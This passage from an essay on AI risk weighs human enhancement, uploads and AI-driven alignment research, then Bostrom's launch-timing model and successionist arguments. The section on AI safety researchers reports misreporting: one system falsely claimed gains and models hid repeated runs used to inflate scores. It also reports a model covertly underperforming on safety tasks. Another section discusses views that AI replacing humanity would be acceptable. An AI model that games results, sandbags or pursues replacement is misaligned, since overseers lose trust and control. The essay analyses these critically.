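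"Always" is too strong, since intelligence can't overcome every physical barrier. But the comparison seems right, because defenders against nanotechnology could at least be more intelligent than the machines they were fighting. Following Bostrom's order means facing the harder danger first to escape the easier one. If superintelligence is coming anyway, that is a strong reason not to hurry its development, though not an objection to the order itself.

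## AI risk: enhancing humans first, or letting AI systems make their successors safe

If superintelligence is the harder danger, someone still has to work out how to align it. In this section, "descendant" means a later researcher, human or artificial, who might do this. One plan is to stop AI development and raise smarter people to solve the problem. AI companies are pursuing nearly the opposite plan, in which AI systems do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

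### Why cleverer people might help

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that people aren't yet intelligent enough to tell whether they have solved it. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept thinking they had found out how to turn lead into gold. People can usually try again after this kind of mistake, as the alchemists did, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed attempt at aligning a superintelligence to kill everyone.

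Some people need less correction from experiments than others. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. This is a guess, since no such people have ever existed. Einstein also spent decades resisting the standard account of quantum mechanics, so brilliance as we know it doesn't reliably make people good judges of their own ideas.

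*HIA and X-risk part 1*, a November 2025 essay by someone who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes a broader case. It begins with the reversal test, which Bostrom had applied to enhancement in general. The argument is that if making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction, and if it would be an odd coincidence for the present level to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably lower the risk.

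The essayist admits this isn't a proof. The weak point is the answer "no" to the opening question. If nobody were clever enough to train a large AI model, there would be no risk from AI, though people would be worse at dealing with plagues and asteroids. So the test is more convincing about danger in general than about AI.

The essayist also argues that good results take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers who only want a powerful AI system can learn from repeated failures, but those who want a safe superintelligence must succeed the first time, so they need to understand the problem in advance. Nobody has the ideas for that yet, or knows how to persuade almost everyone to leave AGI alone for a century. If the obstacle is a lack of ideas, extra brainpower should help safety more than it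 helps the race to build AGI.

Human enhancement might have to speed up alignment research much more than AGI research to make AI safer. Suppose that at present rates AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 15 years and the solution in 30, which is still too late. In this example, the solution arrives first only if enhancement speeds up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AGI. If governments have stopped work on AGI, however, any speed-up in alignment is useful.

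### Faster AI, bad aims and late arrival

Many very clever people already work on making AI more powerful, so a cleverer generation might simply do it faster. The essayist has several replies:

- Cleverer developers would see the danger sooner, as someone at home with exponential growth takes fright at the first thousand cases of a pandemic.
- Developers would find warnings harder to dismiss if they came from a crowd of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed than they were.
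- If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, the public would have less reason to gamble on AGI.

The evidence so far weighs against the hope that developers who see the danger will stop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Pachocki evidently understands the danger, but a company that slows down alone may just lose to its rivals. Ambition can also distort a clever person's judgement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, writes of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that high human intelligence is "no reliable vaccine against motivated reasoning".

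The third reply is stronger, but it needs millions of enhanced people, and they would have to become productive before AGI arrived.

The essayist adds that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, fixing society is a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but the essayist could give the same reply to any objection. The essayist shows that cleverer people would be useful for repairing the damage, but not that they would repair it in time.

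Enhanced people might also have bad aims. Yudkowsky and Soares consider people "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems are not, because enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They accept that it is reasonable to fear that a small group building a superintelligence would seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the members start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

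The altruism condition is easier to apply to adults than to embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be kind. An institution could wait until enhanced children grew up and then recruit the kind ones, but those it rejected would still be enhanced. The essayist prefers making enhancement widely available, so that the majority's ability to restrain wrongdoers grows as much as the wrongdoers' ability to evade restraint. This would protect against a small elite, but it would also give every AI company more intelligent job applicants.

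Timing is the most serious difficulty. A child born in 2028 won't turn 25 until 2053. Choosing among ten embryos would also add only about seven IQ points, far too few to produce someone smarter than von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't experts in biotechnology and that it is very uncertain whether the plan would work. They also say human enhancement can't run alongside AI development, because even greatly enhanced researchers probably couldn't solve alignment under the time pressure of an arms race. They want many such researchers to have years or decades to work on it. If those researchers start in 2053 and need 20 years, governments would have to hold back AI until 2073.

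So enhancement is a proposal for what to do during a ban on advanced AI, not really an alternative to one. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they invite people who dislike enhancement to support the ban anyway and argue about the rest later.

### Uploads before AI

Uploads would avoid the wait for children to grow up, because an upload of an experienced researcher could start work at once. It could also run faster than a brain and make copies of itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists three possible reasons to think uploads would be safer than AI, with a reply to each.

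| Reason to prefer uploads | Reply |
|---|---|
| People understand better how a human mind performs | They know less about how an edited upload would behave, and engineers could design an AI system to be understandable |
| Uploads would inherit human values | A copy good enough to do a job might not be good enough to keep its values, and people often aren't very nice |
| The change to a world of superhuman minds might be slower, leaving more time for control | A slower change makes it likelier that several rival powers emerge |

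Trying to make uploads could also bring dangerous AI sooner. Researchers who learn how parts of the brain work may use that knowledge to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any person's mind. Such AI could arrive before the first working upload, and it might lack human values and have a design that engineers don't understand.

If uploads came first, somebody might still build AI later, and the world would then go through two dangerous changes. By the same arithmetic as for nanotechnology, an upload stage with a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth going through only if it lowers the later risk from AI from 30% to below about 22%. It might, because fast, numerous uploads would be closer in ability to the new AI systems than people are, and so better able to control them. The group that made the first uploads might also have a long enough lead to develop AI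 without hurrying. Bostrom's chapter concludes that uploads would probably make the first change safer, but leaves it unclear whether they would lower the total risk.

In Bostrom's analysis, promoting uploads makes more sense for someone who doubts that ordinary people can solve the control problem and expects uploads and AI to arrive at about the same time. That doubt is still common in 2026, but AI is now well ahead of uploading, since AI systems already do some research and nobody has uploaded a human brain. Uploading, like enhancement, now seems to need a long halt to AI development first.

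### Learning by building

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thinks halting AI development would be a mistake, because the solution to controlling superintelligence will come from progress in AI itself. He separates unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those that we can't. In January 2016 perhaps nobody could make a battery that would drive a car 600 kilometres, but battery designers could expect to get there by continuing the kind of work they were already doing. Nobody had a similar reason to expect a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, so there was no reason to start building cages for one. Agar thinks controlling superintelligence is, like the battery, a problem we can reasonably expect to solve.

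Agar accuses Bostrom of conflating two claims: that people probably can't stop a superintelligence that decides to kill everyone, and that progress in AI is likely to produce such a superintelligence. Bostrom's many stories of machines outwitting the people who control them support the first claim, but only the second is a reason for delay.

Agar rejects the second claim because the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expected the first AI systems with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, its owners will notice and its engineers will fix it. A clumsy system with the goal of starting a nuclear war would have to outwit the people guarding the weapons, and would fail. Engineers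 could therefore teach machines morals while they were still weak, much as parents correct a child. Engineers could also change a machine's program directly, which parents can't do with a teenager's brain. Once there were many machines taught this way, they could restrain any that turned out badly.

Ten years later, Agar's forecast looks partly right. AI systems became capable gradually, and developers have had several chances to correct them. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, nearly eliminated Claude's misbehaviour in fictional test scenarios by changing its training. But programmers can't fix a neural network by rewriting a faulty line of code, and good behaviour taught in one situation doesn't always carry over to others.

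The comparison with batteries also leaves out how people detect failure. They can easily tell that a car that stops after 500 kilometres has not gone 600, but an AI system that has learned to behave well during inspections can look exactly like one that always behaves well. Agar's argument works as long as faults appear while the system is too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst faults to appear only afterwards, when nobody can correct them.

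### AI systems as safety researchers

OpenAI's plan takes Agar's confidence in progress a step further. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also research safety and alignment.

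The same system could help to build more powerful successors. If AI systems did all of that work themselves, this would be full recursive self-improvement, the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965. OpenAI writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach that point safely. According to The Decoder, Anthropic stressed in June that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, but said that people now made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of the company's research.

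OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents managed 79% of the work of checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

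In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from inside OpenAI with projections based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those agents actually handled at OpenAI. For Google, the factor was 41. Doubling from 23% to 46% in seven months is still very fast, so these figures are better evidence about 2026 than about 2028.

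Completing a task that somebody else has defined is also easier than having a good idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI systems could make a discovery comparable to a human one they hadn't seen. They chose a recent paper on SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same problem and 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip), without internet access. Each system had to think of a technique, program it, test it and keep improving it.

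Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for that. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although Fable 5 reported that it had. Newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO did better but still didn't match the original. When Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper, it didn't match the original either. So the models had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

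This was one task, and a system that fails to match a particular human discovery might still make others. The way the systems reported their results is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on them. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

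Owen and Bye caught this because they had a numerical score, a human result to compare it with, and the systems' notes. Safety research often has no such score. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this undermines the whole plan, because nobody can train an AI system to produce good alignment ideas without a way to tell which ideas are good. They add that a system able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't solve would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

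An AI system may also be less willing to do safety research than other work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

People who favour the plan can answer that no single system has to solve everything. Each one could make the next a little safer, while people checked every step. In one small example, Claude's ethical advice made another model behave better. But mistakes can build up. If each system has a 2% chance of passing on a serious fault that nobody notices and later systems never repair, the chance of at least one such fault over ten handovers is 18%. That chance could be lower or higher depending on how well and how diligently the later systems do safety research.

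The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that handing tasks to AI systems will lead smoothly to handing them research. He expects AI systems to take any job that somebody can specify clearly, leaving people with the work in between, which is hard to describe but still essential. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to keep control. He would rather governments regulated fully automatic self-improvement than the amount of computing power a company uses. OpenAI's data partly support his view. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Whether the bottleneck lasts depends partly on AI companies, which are spending heavily to remove it.

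### What waiting costs

A ban on superintelligence that lasted until enhanced children grew up would lead to more deaths if the technology could have cured diseases and ageing in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long a wait is worth it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

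The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

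(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
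- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate now, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

The formula's rule is to wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. The table gives some results.

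| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research makes moderate or slow progress. Very fast research finishes soon, while waiting for very slow research mostly isn't worth the deaths that happen while people wait. Bostrom also accounts for people caring less about years in the distant future, or disliking gambles with their lives. These refinements change the waiting times, but most of the best delays are still modest.

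The model can also compare waiting for enhanced researchers with launching today. During a 25-year wait, about 46% of the people now alive would die. Even if the researchers then removed the risk completely, waiting would be better than launching today only if today's risk were above about 45%. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than that. The next table assumes 95%.

| Plan, if the risk today is 95% | Expected years of life per person |
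|---|---|
| Launch now | 70 |
| Ordinary research lowers the risk 5% a year; launch after 21 years | 577 |
| Wait 25 years for enhanced researchers who remove the risk | 768 |
| Ordinary research lowers the risk 10% a year; launch after 15 years | 787 |

So someone could accept Bostrom's model and still want the long wait. On these numbers, enhancement is clearly better if ordinary research lowers the risk by 5% a year and slightly worse if it lowers it by 10%. But the assumption that enhanced researchers would be ready in 25 years and then succeed at once is very generous.

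### Fast, then slow

In Bostrom's more detailed model, the pace of safety research varies. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year that is nearly as good, and then diminishing returns. The best plan is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use.

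This plan depends partly on AI systems being good safety researchers. If they quietly do the work badly, as Astra did, the rapid progress may not come, and people will have rushed to the most dangerous point for little benefit. Researchers would still gain from testing the finished system. But tests like those in Bostrom's model can't distinguish well between similar levels of risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90%.

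Progress in ordinary medicine would reduce the number of people who die while AGI is delayed. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. They could then delay the launch for 50 years, and fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at today's rate. Such a breakthrough would strengthen the case for enhancing humans first more than any advance in the genetics of intelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live until the enhanced researchers were ready.

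Bostrom also warns that real pauses may go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, some countries might cheat, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. The world government or treaty needed to enforce a long ban might become tyrannical. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would face several of these dangers, since it would have to be worldwide and last for decades.

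Work can move around a restriction, as happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August 2026. After the company limited research on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing power going to them in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of that lost computing power shifted to other models. This happened within a single company that was trying to be careful, and stopping rival countries from moving their work elsewhere would be much harder.

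### Häggström's criticism

Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming, particularly because in some versions of the model the best choice is to launch at once even with a 95% risk of disaster. He mainly objects that the model counts only people alive today, though Bostrom had spent much of his career stressing the importance of the enormous number of people who might live later. Including them could favour a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a 50-year delay would prevent very few.

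Bostrom says that he is leaving future generations for another paper and that his results don't by themselves support any policy. Häggström thinks this is a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and he fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. Calling the restriction an excuse is unfair, because the paper's subtitle includes the words "Existing People". But the worry about policymakers is reasonable, because "swift to harbor" is much easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

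Häggström also points out that people want more than long, good lives, which are all the model measures. Many care about what happens after their deaths. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of killing everybody for a chance of living to 1,000. He has no survey to prove this, and someone with a fatal illness might answer differently. Bostrom himself notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

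Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for everyone's consent because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which is a serious gap in a paper about risking everyone's life. But a delay would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it, because about 62 million people die each year and some of them would rather have taken the chance. A worldwide vote could at least include those people, but not the enhanced researchers Yudkowsky and Soares are hoping for, since almost none of them have been born.

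## Whether it matters morally which descendants inherit the future

Häggström wants Bostrom's calculation to include the people who might live later. Doing so first requires deciding whether AI systems that replaced humanity would count among those people or would have prevented them from existing. This section uses "descendant" in its broadest sense, to mean any later person or AI system that exists partly because of people alive now, since the dispute is about which of these descendants matter morally.

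### What counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's best-known definition of an existential risk covers anything that threatens to wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently destroy most of its potential for good. AI systems are intelligent and come from Earth. If they also count as life, a future in which they replaced everyone and flourished for a billion years wouldn't be an existential catastrophe under this definition.

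Other definitions refer to humanity, as Sauchelli explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Hilary Greaves's definition refers to the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's refers to humanity failing to survive, which they take to include near-extinction and loss of autonomy. On their definition, AI systems replacing everyone would be a catastrophe, however well the systems did afterwards. A future in which kindly AI systems kept people healthy and happy but made all the important decisions could also be a catastrophe.

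"Humanity" can also be defined broadly. Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, so an AI system with a conscience would count. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", which excludes AI systems. Sauchelli objects that she doesn't sufficiently explain why it should matter to us that the bodies are human.

Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about the risk. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of ending the human species, and in a third of those cases flourishing AI systems take over. Someone who counts only people would put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and someone who counts all intelligent life would put it at 20%.

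Sauchelli argues that the answer also depends on what we are. Animalists think each of us is an organism. Others think each of us is a mind, but they disagree about whether such a mind needs a biological brain. The table shows what four versions of these views imply about whether "we" would still exist.

| What happens | We are *Homo sapiens* organisms | We are organisms of that species or one suitably related to it | We are minds that need a biological brain | We are minds that a machine could also have |
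|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new species evolves from ours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machinery replaces everything except our brains | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone becomes an upload | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conscious AI systems replace everyone | No | No | No | Possibly |

Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk wouldn't regard the second case as extinction. If so, they think of themselves as minds, and they shouldn't describe the danger from AI as a danger to *Homo sapiens* as such.

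A conscious AI system might be the same kind of thing as we are without continuing any particular person's life. Conscious aliens might also be the same kind of thing, but if they settled on Earth after we had all died, few people would say that we had survived.

### The worthy successor

In September 2025 Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Samuel wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), on condition of naming only the keynote speakers. The audience consisted of successionists, who think that AI systems may or should take over from humanity, and some who wanted people to merge with machines. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the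 audience that AI should remain a tool, and the organiser, Dan Faggella, called him brave for coming.

Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that AI systems might extend it much further than humanity can and have blissful experiences that people can't imagine. On his view, it would then be petty to tie all our moral hopes to human chromosomes. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. Training on human text is weak support for that conclusion, because it has passed on human knowledge and manners much more reliably than human values.

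Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, puts a similar view more cautiously. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quotes him as saying, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. He thinks it would be OK for AI systems to wipe people out if they really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be.

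Most parents don't want the button, but they also don't expect their children to kill them. A parent who did expect that would seek police protection. Sutton's main claim also depends on whether people are holding the universe back. DNA may well not be sacred, but it doesn't follow that they are.

Faggella's torch is a poor image for replacement, because one torch can light another without going out. If what matters is spreading consciousness through the galaxy, AI systems could do that while people stayed on Earth. A reader of Nina Panickssery's essay *Why I am not a successionist* proposed a boundary that would give ordinary human life everything within a billion light years and more adventurous minds the rest. If minds from Earth can reach about 10 billion light years, as another reader suggested, people would keep roughly a thousandth of the reachable volume (0.1³).

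The enormous future that successionists hope for is also a reason for patience. If it lasts a billion years, spending a thousand of them finding out which AI systems are conscious, and whether their lives are good, would use up only a millionth of it. If nothing else went wrong during that delay, it would be worthwhile even if it improved the chance of a good outcome by only slightly more than one in a million. Things could go wrong, and waiting is hard when rivals don't wait. But the size of the future doesn't support the advice of effective accelerationism, a movement founded in 2022, to develop advanced AI as fast as possible even at humanity's expense.

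### Value to someone

Samuel's own answer to the successionists is that nothing is valuable from a cosmic standpoint. Value is "always value to someone", and we are valuable to ourselves. So when Faggella says AI systems might be more valuable than people, Samuel asks who they would be more valuable to.

This is a good question for anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but it doesn't settle the matter. AI systems with experiences could also be valuable to themselves, and Faggella could say that their future is valuable to Faggella. The argument shifts the dispute from what is best to whose preferences should decide. The successionists have a weak case on that question, because they are few and everyone else would have to live, or die, with the result.

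One reader of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* thinks it's too early to rule out every kind of succession. Anyone who explains what makes human lives valuable has to admit that something else might have more of it. If love is what makes them valuable, a being could exist that loves more deeply than we do.

Even if a better being could exist, nobody is obliged to make room for it. Replacing humanity with a race of blissful AI systems would give eight billion people a complaint, while deciding not to build them would leave nobody who missed out. Total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible whoever has it, will reject this distinction and count the missing bliss as a loss. The distinction also weakens once conscious AI systems exist, because they could then have complaints of their own.

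### Grandchildren with strange values

Hanson asks why people accept that their grandchildren will have different values but panic when machines might. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would count against human descendants too. To show this, he divides all future creatures who will have changed into a small "us" and a big "them". If nobody can predict what changed minds will want, and they kill whoever is weaker, then the big group will kill the small one, and we would have to prevent the big group from existing.

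One could reply that machines will change faster than people and that their desires are easier to alter. Hanson thinks human culture already makes people very pliable. He also doubts that change per year matters, as opposed to change relative to the events the creatures themselves experience. But change per year does matter to people living alongside the machines. If an AI civilisation ran a thousand times faster than ours, ten centuries of drift in its values would take one year, and people would have only that year to respond.

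Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge against people who fear AI in three steps. First, they fear AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems to be more violent and to want worthless things. Second, neither expectation is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore just prejudice in favour of one's own group. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which Hanson supports by saying that AI systems will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume.

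Carlsmith finds the claim about AI systems under-argued. Hanson relies partly on laws and social pressure to keep AI systems from murdering people, but those may not bind systems that hold most of the hard power. The claim about humans interests Carlsmith more. Suppose it is true that, without any AI, our descendants' values would drift until their world looked worthless to us even after careful thought. People who care about the future would then have a reason to worry about human drift as well, but not a reason to stop worrying about AI.

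A good reply from Hanson is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of whatever process produced their own values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. The better test is whether the Greeks would have been glad if they had thought it through. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could have persuaded him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

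That defence works only for changes produced by reasoning, and Hanson believes most change came from competition and accident. On his account, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after long reflection, so it is hard to see why their example should make anyone relaxed about descendants. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is right to connect this with controlling AI systems. The unease is reasonable, but it is a reason to interfere carefully and leave later people room to improve on our ideas, not to accept whatever they come to value.

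Another answer to Hanson is that human descendants will vary within a narrower range than AI systems, because human brains limit what a culture can get people to want. An engineer designing an AI system doesn't have to respect those limits. A hunter-gatherer who visited a modern city would understand little of it but would recognise parents with children, quarrels, jokes and people in love. If engineers had trained AI systems to want only housework, those systems might leave behind a planet of spotless, empty houses, where the same visitor would find nothing to care about.

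This justifies treating the two lineages differently, but less than it first appears. The human range includes slavery and genocide, so a narrow range isn't necessarily good, and gene editing could widen the human one. AI systems that learn from human writing may also start out much closer to us than the housework machines do.

### Favouring one's own kind

Panickssery would object to AI systems replacing humanity even if they had good values. Panickssery would not sterilise or kill family members so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and feels the same about humanity. This is a preference rather than a theory of value. Panickssery thinks it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, just as it would be odd to expect strangers to prefer Panickssery's family to their own.

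Panickssery would accept gradual change in which each generation endorses the next and nobody replaces anyone, as when apes slowly became people. This differs from a case in which apes raise llamas for meat until the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over. Panickssery also cares about every generation for its own sake, not just about where the chain ends.

One reader replied that evolution also gave people a strong urge to hurt their opponents, which decent people work hard to suppress. An instinct therefore needs a further reason before anyone should act on it. Most people can give one for loving their families, since such love does little harm and is much of what they live for. It is less clear that they can give one for loving their species. People have often used loyalty to their own kind to excuse cruelty to others, and they could use it to excuse cruelty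 to conscious AI systems.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander (2024) distinguishes this loyalty from self-defence. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Alexander thinks even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who once accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, would fight them. It would likewise be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. People could object to the invasion without believing that humans are special, because the aliens would be violating rights to life, liberty and property.

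Alexander's argument rules out replacement by force, but not a peaceful replacement in which AI systems respect everyone's rights while people have fewer and fewer children and eventually die out. Anyone who thinks that would be terrible needs something like Panickssery's preference to justify that view.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to turn such preferences into a formula. An agent should value an outcome at

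S = Σ c × w,

where w is how well each being's life is going and c is how strongly that being is connected to the agent, from 0 to 1. Connection depends on shared information, such as memories, projects and values, so a parent may save their own child rather than two strangers. If several beings carry the same piece of information, they split the credit for it. A community can use the formula too, with its shared history in place of one person's.

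Hendrycks applies this to what he calls the temptation of replacement. One possible world has a billion people with wonderful lives, and another has a hundred trillion AI systems whose lives are barely worth living. If each person's wellbeing is 100 and each AI system's is 0.01, the totals are 100 billion for the people and 1 trillion for the AI systems, so someone who only adds up wellbeing should prefer the AI systems. But because beings split the credit for what they share, their connections can't add up to more than 1. If the people carry the community's whole pattern, their world scores 100. The AI systems' world could score at most 0.01, however many AI systems it had.

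The formula works well at keeping crowds of barely contented machines from outweighing people, but less well with a few ecstatic ones. A single AI system with a wellbeing of 10,000 would match the people's score of 100 by carrying only 1% of the pattern. Hendrycks says that a newly built machine of this sort would have no connection to the community. But a machine trained on the community's writing would have some, and Hanson would say it had a great deal.

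### Loyalty to people alive today

Some people reverse the appeal to kinship. They are loyal to the people who exist now rather than to a species that includes everyone who might ever be born. Within a few decades, people alive today may work with AI systems, trade with them and owe their lives to medicines those systems discover, but they will never meet their own descendants in 2400. On average, a descendant ten generations away inherits about 0.1% of a particular ancestor's DNA (1/2¹⁰), beyond what all humans share. So people today may share more interests with future AI systems than with remote human descendants.

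The argument is sound about remote descendants, and it explains why someone might want AI soon. But it compares AI systems of the near future with people of the distant future. The AI systems of 2400 will be strangers too, and the human descendants of the near future are today's children and grandchildren, whom people know and love. Shared interests also depend on alignment, since a system that cured diseases for ten years and then killed everyone would not have shared its patients' interests. And the argument doesn't support replacing people with AI systems, because the people replaced in the near future would be the people we should be loyal to if the argument is right.

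### Whether the successors would experience anything

Most successionist arguments assume that the successors would be conscious. If they weren't, what Faggella wants us to pass on would be lost. Alexander thinks that if consciousness disappeared from the universe, everything of value might be lost, and isn't sure that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious. Consciousness might come with all complex information processing, or with only a small part of it. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AI systems have nothing like them.

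Philosophers haven't settled whether AI systems could be conscious. Sauchelli is not yet convinced that digital machines could have the kind of consciousness that makes us what we are. Hanson thinks joy and happiness are probably common among minds. AI systems' statements about themselves are weak evidence either way, because the systems have learned from billions of sentences in which people described their own feelings.

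Suppose AI successors would have lives ten times as valuable as ours if they were conscious and worth nothing if they weren't. A total utilitarian would then value replacing humanity and keeping it equally if there were a 10% chance that the successors were conscious. If their lives would be a million times as valuable, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough. Reasoning like this can justify betting everyone's life on almost any guess, which is a good reason to distrust it. The bet is also unnecessary if people and AI systems can live side by side.

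Consciousness also isn't enough, because conscious successors could be miserable, and a universe full of miserable beings would be worse than an empty one. Alexander would want successors to be distinct individuals instead of one enormous mind, and to care about things like art and philosophy. Any clever machine will study physics, because physics is useful for almost every goal. But music may have begun as a by-product of how human brains work, so an AI system optimised for another purpose might not care about it.

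### Likely, acceptable or desirable

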